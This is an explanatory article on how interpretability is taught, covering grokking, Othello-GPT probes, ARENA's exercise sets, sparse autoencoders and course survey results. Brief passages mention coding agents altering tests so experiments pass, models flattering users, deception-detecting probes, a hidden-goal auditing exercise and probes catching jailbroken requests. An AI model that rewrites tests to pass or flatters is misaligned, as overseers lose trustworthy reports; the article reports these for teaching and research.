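Nanda's algorithm is one of several that networks can learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the follow-up work. In that work, changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, and one-layer networks without attention used every frequency instead of a handful. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover all these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had pointed out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition,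 and extended the idea of adding angles to other mathematical groups.

Models also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but a student who had learned only to apply an ordinary Fourier transform would miss how they do it. Earlier researchers found all the frequencies in use and concluded that the algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. After a transform based on the exponents, the pattern is sparse again and shows that the model is adding exponents.

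### The filmed replication and the ARENA exercises

In March 2023, Nanda and Jess Smith, a co-author of the paper, published a three-part video in which they code a replication and discuss each step. In the first part, *A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (2023), they train the model and see it grok. According to *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, Nanda's page for the series, they reverse-engineer the algorithm in the second part and follow the progress measures through training in the third. Nanda called the series an experiment with a new format. Viewers can see the order in which the two researchers try things, which a finished notebook doesn't show.

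ARENA's version is set 1.5.2, "Grokking & Modular Arithmetic". McDougall supplies a finished training run with a saved copy of the model from every 100 epochs, so students can start the analysis straight away.

In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) described working through the set with Régis Schiavi after a group at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, had finished most of the ARENA course. Balcells found it "a step up in difficulty compared to the rest of the course". The hardest idea was rearranging 12,769 inputs into a grid. Balcells also found it counterintuitive to plot one embedding dimension across all 113 numbers, because looking at the whole vector for one number seemed more natural. Balcells never fully followed the argument for how the neurons multiply waves, which ARENA calls "handwavey", and accepted it on trust.

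When Balcells kept only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ parts of the logits, the loss fell by a factor of more than 100. The section on training had far fewer exercises and a lot of pre-written code, so students practise the Fourier analysis but mostly read about the progress measures. That seems the wrong way round if the aim is to prepare people for research on other models, since the Fourier analysis is the part least likely to transfer. These details about the exercises come from one learner's account from 2024.

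### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can flip discs far from where it was played, it is hard to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

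*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model saw each game as a sequence of squares, such as F5 D6 C5, and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

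Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the board by using probes, small classifiers trained to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

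Nanda was suspicious of this, because a powerful probe can compute some of the board state itself. In the extreme case, it could extract the list of moves and calculate the board from them. He also expected models to store features as directions in activation space, and much of interpretability would become harder if they didn't. Chris Olah had independently predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, expected a non-linear one.

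### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda's 2023 write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, has its own notebook. The main results took him about 20 hours. He noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. The model plays both sides, so "white" and "black" are awkward categories for it. The next move depends on whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. In those terms, the neuron detects an empty square at C0, the opponent's disc at D1 and the player's own disc at E2. These lie on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move.

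A little algebra shows why the first linear probe failed. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. Then

$$\text{colour} = s \times m,$$

where $+1$ means black. A linear probe can add multiples of $s$ and $m$ but can't multiply them. The direction for $m$ points to black on half the moves and to white on the other half, so over a whole game it carries almost no information about colour.

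The failed linear probe for black, white and empty squares should still find the empty ones, because they look the same to both players. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed between black and white for the rest would score about 76%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured 75% in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. When they trained a linear probe with the labels mine, yours and empty, it reached 99.6%, slightly better than the best non-linear probe on the original labels.

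### Editing the board

Even an accurate probe may find information that the model never uses, so Nanda edited the activations to check. He took the residual stream after layer 4, reversed its component along one square's "mine or yours" direction, and ran the remaining layers. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board. He called this the weakest part of the project because he looked at only a few examples and had to adjust the strength of the edit for some of them. He noted that legal moves usually have a log probability near −2 and illegal ones near −11. An edit that raises a newly legal move's log probability from −11 to −4 makes the move about 1,100 times more likely, but still much less likely than the other legal moves.

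Nanda and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,000 positions, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer. If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, they take the model's top $N$ predictions and count both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Flipping a disc's colour gave these averages:

| Method | Average errors |
|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 |
| Gradient-based edit through the non-linear probe | 0.12 |
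| Adding the linear direction | 0.10 |

Each wrong move in the top $N$ counts twice, as an inclusion and as an omission, so 0.10 means about one wrong move in every 20 edits. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors. The linear method needs only an addition at each layer, whereas Li and colleagues had to run an optimiser, so it makes a much better teaching example.

The board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common towards the end. It may have simpler rules for a nearly full board. Edits still work on late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use the board alongside whatever else it has learned.

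Others have repeated the main result. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the probes and used them to make nearly perfect edits. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a learner's project, trained a model on a 6 × 6 board that predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time, and found that linear probes worked on it too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, and found that the models' board features were very similar. So the finding doesn't depend on one model, although all of these results are about Othello.

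### What toy models leave out

A student who finishes the addition exercises has seen a complete explanation pass severe tests, which is rare in this field. Nanda makes the same point in a later review attached to the original grokking post. He thinks the work's main contribution was proving that a trained network can be reverse-engineered, and he mentions a researcher he mentored who entered the field because of the work.

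Nanda also thinks people overrate the grokking work. The Fourier techniques help little with real models, grokking appears only in a narrow range of settings, and readers "often underestimate the difficulty jump" to even a one-layer language model. He considers further work on purely algorithmic tasks "largely played out". Language models are harder because nobody can run one on every possible input or know beforehand which variables it ought to compute, and one behaviour may draw on many circuits at once. Students can't experience these difficulties through the exercises.

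Othello-GPT is better practice because the student has to discover what the model represents, the obvious labels turn out to be wrong, and some of the model remains unexplained. But the game still has a single correct board state at each move, and training strongly favors representing it. Nanda roughly estimates that the board takes up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. A language model would benefit less from devoting that large a share to any one topic. He thought that studying Othello-GPT could plausibly teach general lessons about transformers, but warned against concluding much from it about whether language models contain world models.

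ARENA has treated this material as optional. The README for its third version makes only the first two transformer sets compulsory and weakly recommends starting the rest with IOI, superposition or function vectors. *Unit 2* of BlueDot's course, which is based on ARENA, also lists the grokking exercises as optional. The exercises were still in use in July 2026, when the *Capstone* of arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial study guide, made them the final week's work.

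ARENA also has a set based on the Othello notebook, though it isn't in the README's list of highlights. McDougall announced no removals when he reorganised the chapter in *New ARENA material*, so both sets should still be available. One of the sets he added that year teaches linear probes on real language models, so students no longer need the Othello set to learn about them.

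## How ARENA trains researchers with the material, and the results

ARENA's in-person course spends five days on the whole transformer chapter. The eighth run lasted from May 25 to June 26, 2026, and covered the chapter from June 1 to 5. ARENA lists the topics as GPT models, training and sampling, TransformerLens, induction heads, IOI, superposition (how a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions), linear probes, activation oracles, attribution graphs, inference-time intervention and sparse autoencoders. The list doesn't include grokking or Othello.

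### Lectures, pairs and teaching assistants

The day opens with a lecture, and participants then work through exercises in pairs. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant on Slack. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and ARENA uses the answers about partners in an algorithm meant to pair people who work well together. McDougall was one of four teaching assistants on the course. He also spoke during the interpretability week, as did Arthur Conmy, a colleague at Google DeepMind, and Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute. Nanda, who had spoken in the previous two runs, did not speak in this one.

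Nine of the 26 people who finished the course chose this week as their favourite part, more than chose any other. Several found its pace more intense than that of the other weeks, and some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. McDougall had added three exercise sets to the chapter that February and estimated one to two days for each, so the new sets alone could fill the week. Even before that, some participants in ARENA's sixth run, in September 2025, thought the interpretability content should get two weeks.

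About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures across the course, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. Opinions differed most on pair programming, which many called the most valuable format for the material. ARENA is considering bookable sessions with teaching assistants and afternoon drop-ins for the hardest days.

### Where the week fits in Nanda's advice

Nanda used to send beginners to his notebooks for code. In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (2023), he suggested skimming the main demo, copying the useful parts into a project, and going through the demo properly only if that failed. In his earlier *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), he had also recommended McDougall's tutorials and suggested that readers aim to understand 80% of the solutions.

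By September 2025, Nanda had worked this into a path with three stages. The first is learning the basics, for at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. He treats ARENA as the coding tutorial for this stage but tells readers to be ruthless about what they skip:

| ARENA set, as numbered in 2025 | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|
| 1.1, building a transformer | Essential skill; a great tutorial for it |
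| 1.2, introduction to interpretability | Essential, especially the first three sections |
| 1.4.1, IOI and activation patching | Recommended |
| 1.3.2, sparse autoencoders | Worthwhile; learn to use one, don't worry about training one |

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda orders research skills by how quickly a beginner finds out whether they got something right. When debugging an experiment, they find out within minutes or hours, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. So he tells beginners to borrow a problem, for example by extending a published paper, and practise the skills with quick feedback on it. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. When they find a pattern, they should assume it is false until they have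 tried hard to disprove it.

In the third stage, people work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they switch projects unless the current one is going well. They also gradually take on the slower skills of choosing problems and writing up results.

ARENA ends with a week of capstone projects, and the June run also had a hackathon, so someone who completes the course has covered much of Nanda's first stage and started on the second. Six of the 26 thought the course was too short, mainly because they wanted time to review and catch up. Nanda would probably tell most of them to move on to a project anyway, since he tells people not to expect to feel finished with the basics. That seems right for someone who understands activation patching but feels shaky about it, though less obviously so for someone who never reached those exercises.

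### Sparse autoencoders, probes and the 2026 revision

The chapter's material on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how quickly this subject can change. An SAE in its basic form takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$ and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

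The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$, and the second penalises active features, so most entries of $f$ are zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each entry then represents one recognisable concept.

After Anthropic published a paper on the method, Nanda replicated its work on a one-layer language model. His *Open Source Replication and Commentary* (2023) included trained autoencoders and a Colab tutorial on loading and interpreting them. McDougall's first SAE exercises, made for ARENA's third run, covered similar material and probably drew on that tutorial, but in his announcement he mentions only conversations with Nanda. Students could find a feature that responds to code for Django, a web framework, and strongly predicts the token "django".

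McDougall expanded the exercises considerably in October 2024, as he describes in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*. Students could begin with a toy network that represents five known features in fewer dimensions, and train an SAE until it recovered all five. They then moved to real language models. The expanded set also returned to two of Nanda's subjects, with exercises on using attention-layer SAEs to study the IOI circuit and on training an SAE on an MLP layer of Othello-GPT.

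In February 2026, McDougall split this material in two. Set 1.3.3 now covers individual SAEs, and 1.4.2 covers circuits made of SAE features. He also added three topics:

- **Linear probes.** Students replicate two pieces of research, one on how models represent true and false statements and another on detecting deception.
- **Activation oracles.** These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. The exercises follow a published demo notebook closely, but students also assemble an oracle's prompts and hooks themselves.
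- **Attribution graphs.** Such a graph maps how features influence one another, and the output, on a particular prompt. Students write the code that computes and prunes one before they use a ready-made library.

Nanda's own views had shifted by then. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". His team had tested whether they could detect harmful requests from a model's activations, even when the requests contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. SAEs should have had an advantage if their features were real concepts, but simple linear probes did much better. Nanda warned against being too impressed by the 99.9% detection rate that Wiblin mentioned, because people had not yet had much chance to try to fool the probes.

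The penalty term causes one weakness of SAEs. If a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant", an accurate description of "elephant" has two active features. The SAE can lower its penalty by including the first feature in the second, which leaves a feature that means roughly "starts with E, but isn't elephant". Nanda considers this problem fixable and still likes SAEs for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. A team with SAEs won an exercise at Anthropic in which teams competed to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. For a concept that researchers can already illustrate with examples, a probe uses fewer resources and was more accurate in his team's tests.

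McDougall knew these results first-hand because he and Nanda co-authored *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025) with Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The paper announced that their team was moving away from SAEs. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that this led to ARENA's set on probes, and ARENA already listed linear probes as a topic in September 2025. The revision also gave students more work on SAE circuits, since attribution graphs use transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs and take even more compute to train.

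### Exercises when AI can write the code

When McDougall relaxed ARENA's advice against AI assistants, he leaned towards telling people to use language models to get through the exercises faster and to complete only those that seem worth the time. The new ARENA website has a sidebar where students can ask a language model about the material, and a planner that builds a schedule around their preferences.

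McDougall gives four reasons why people still need the exercises when a coding agent could replicate a paper. He has tested the notebooks, so students don't lose hours to broken imports or models that are no longer available. The explanations and tests introduce ideas in a sensible order. The text connects each experiment to the rest of the field. Some exercises also give students practice at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

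The first reason has probably weakened most, because agents have become much better at repairing code. The second has probably weakened too, because models can also write exercises. Nanda suggests asking a model for exercises in ARENA's format, with blank functions and tests, and one researcher he mentored recommends this as an easier way to start. But beginners have trouble judging whether such exercises teach the right thing, and a set that an expert has checked avoids that problem.

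McDougall's last and strongest reason is that an agent can write a decent first version of an experiment and a test for it, but when asked to improve the result, it may alter the test so that the experiment passes. In one of his new exercise sets, outside the transformer chapter, students get a failed steering experiment and have to find out what in the model's workings caused the failure. (Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.) An AI assistant can help, but a student who simply accepts its first explanation hasn't done the exercise.

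Nanda recommends using language models throughout the learning process, with precautions. He has students explain a technique in their own words and ask a model for criticism. Because models tend to flatter, he advises students to pretend that somebody else wrote the explanation. Asking for criticism is a better use of an assistant than having it fill in the blanks, because the student has to produce something the model can correct. ARENA has not published a comparison of people who learned with and without such help. Ways of working with coding agents were among the June participants' most frequent requests for new material.

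### What participants reported

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last, asking them to rate themselves out of ten. In June, average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to either 6.3 or 6.4, as ARENA's report gives both figures. Confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks. ARENA had asked many of the same questions in the previous run, and the results for three runs look like this:

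| | September 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 or 6.4 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The large rise in every run is decent evidence that people leave feeling much more able to do this work. Smaller differences between runs are hard to interpret. ARENA calls the structure of the first two runs essentially identical, yet final confidence in interpretability differed by 0.9 points. A gap of that size can evidently come from who happens to attend, so the lower scores in June aren't evidence that the revision made the chapter worse or better.

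The falling estimate of self-study time is harder to explain. If better AI assistants had made it easier to learn alone, the estimate for the whole course should have fallen too, but it rose from 9.4 weeks to 9.6 between January and June. A simpler possibility is that some participants covered only half the material, which would take less time to learn elsewhere. ARENA offers no explanation. All three numbers are guesses, because nobody in these surveys studied alone for comparison.

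Self-ratings can understate or overstate progress. Some participants in the sixth run said they had not known at the start how much they didn't know, which would make their progress look smaller than it was. When ARENA asked in June, most people thought their first ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought the opposite. People who have just spent five enjoyable weeks on a course may also rate its effects generously. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a practical interpretability test at the start and end of the course would be more informative than any of these ratings.

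The participants were also not typical learners. ARENA received 571 applications and started with 27 people, selected for their programming ability and likelihood of pursuing AI safety. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Many of them would have learned a lot in those five weeks without the programme. The most useful comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a place, but ARENA's published figures don't cover them.

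It is even harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from Nanda's notebooks. The questions about circuits and transformers are the most relevant, because they cover the same topics as the IOI demo, the induction head search and the GPT-2 template. But participants learned those topics through exercises that McDougall had written or rewritten, after a lecture and with help from a partner and a teaching assistant. The ratings also cover all five weeks, including the final projects and an optional week on neural networks. One participant did single out the day spent building GPT-2, saying it felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours".

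### Careers

At the end of the June run, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so these jobs can't count as results of it. The other 20 were at various stages:

| Position at the end of the course | Participants |
|---|---|
| In one or more hiring processes | 6 |
| Actively applying | 8 |
| Planning to apply later | 5 |
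| Not planning to work in AI safety | 1 |

Two of the six participants in hiring processes said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and its host, the London Initiative for Safe AI. That is the clearest sign of an effect on careers, although it may be due more to the people they met than to the exercises. ARENA collected these answers on the last day, too early to know who would be hired. In the sixth run, four people had confirmed offers, some of which were to continue work they were already doing.

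Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability as the industry's priorities change. Nanda has some sympathy with this view. He told Wiblin that interpretability attracts too many people relative to other safety work, partly because the puzzles are so appealing and partly because it has better teaching materials. He thought someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. But he said learning some interpretability can still help a person who is struggling to get into any part of AI safety, because it builds technical skills without much computing power.

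The course also leaves people well short of what most jobs in the field require. Nanda thinks his curriculum prepares people to start independent research, which is often enough for an academic lab, but he thinks most industry labs expect considerably stronger engineering. He recommends mentoring programmes such as MATS, where newcomers spend several months on a project with an established researcher. He had supervised about 50 people there by mid-2025, and said that people new to the field often had a paper at a top conference after three or four months. MATS, like ARENA, has a selective application process, so its participants' success isn't a clean test of the teaching either.

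### Learning without the programme

Most people who use the exercises will never attend the course, and much less is known about their progress. Some have written their own study guides. *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, from arena-in-12-weeks, makes set 1.2 the third week of a longer plan and adds a glossary. Another independent page, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, prepares readers for the same notebook by ranking the evidence it produces: attention patterns give clues, attribution measures a component's contribution, and the weights reveal the mechanism. These guides show that people want to study the material at home, but they don't show how many finish it.

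The main difficulty with the course seems to be finishing it. In a reply to McDougall's 2026 announcement, one reader said they had stalled partway through ARENA and taken a long break, but that the new sets made them want to resume. The members of the Recurse Center group, who got through most of the course, studied it together. A participant in the June run thought that the programme had not taught the material much faster than studying alone would have, and that its main benefit was providing "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".
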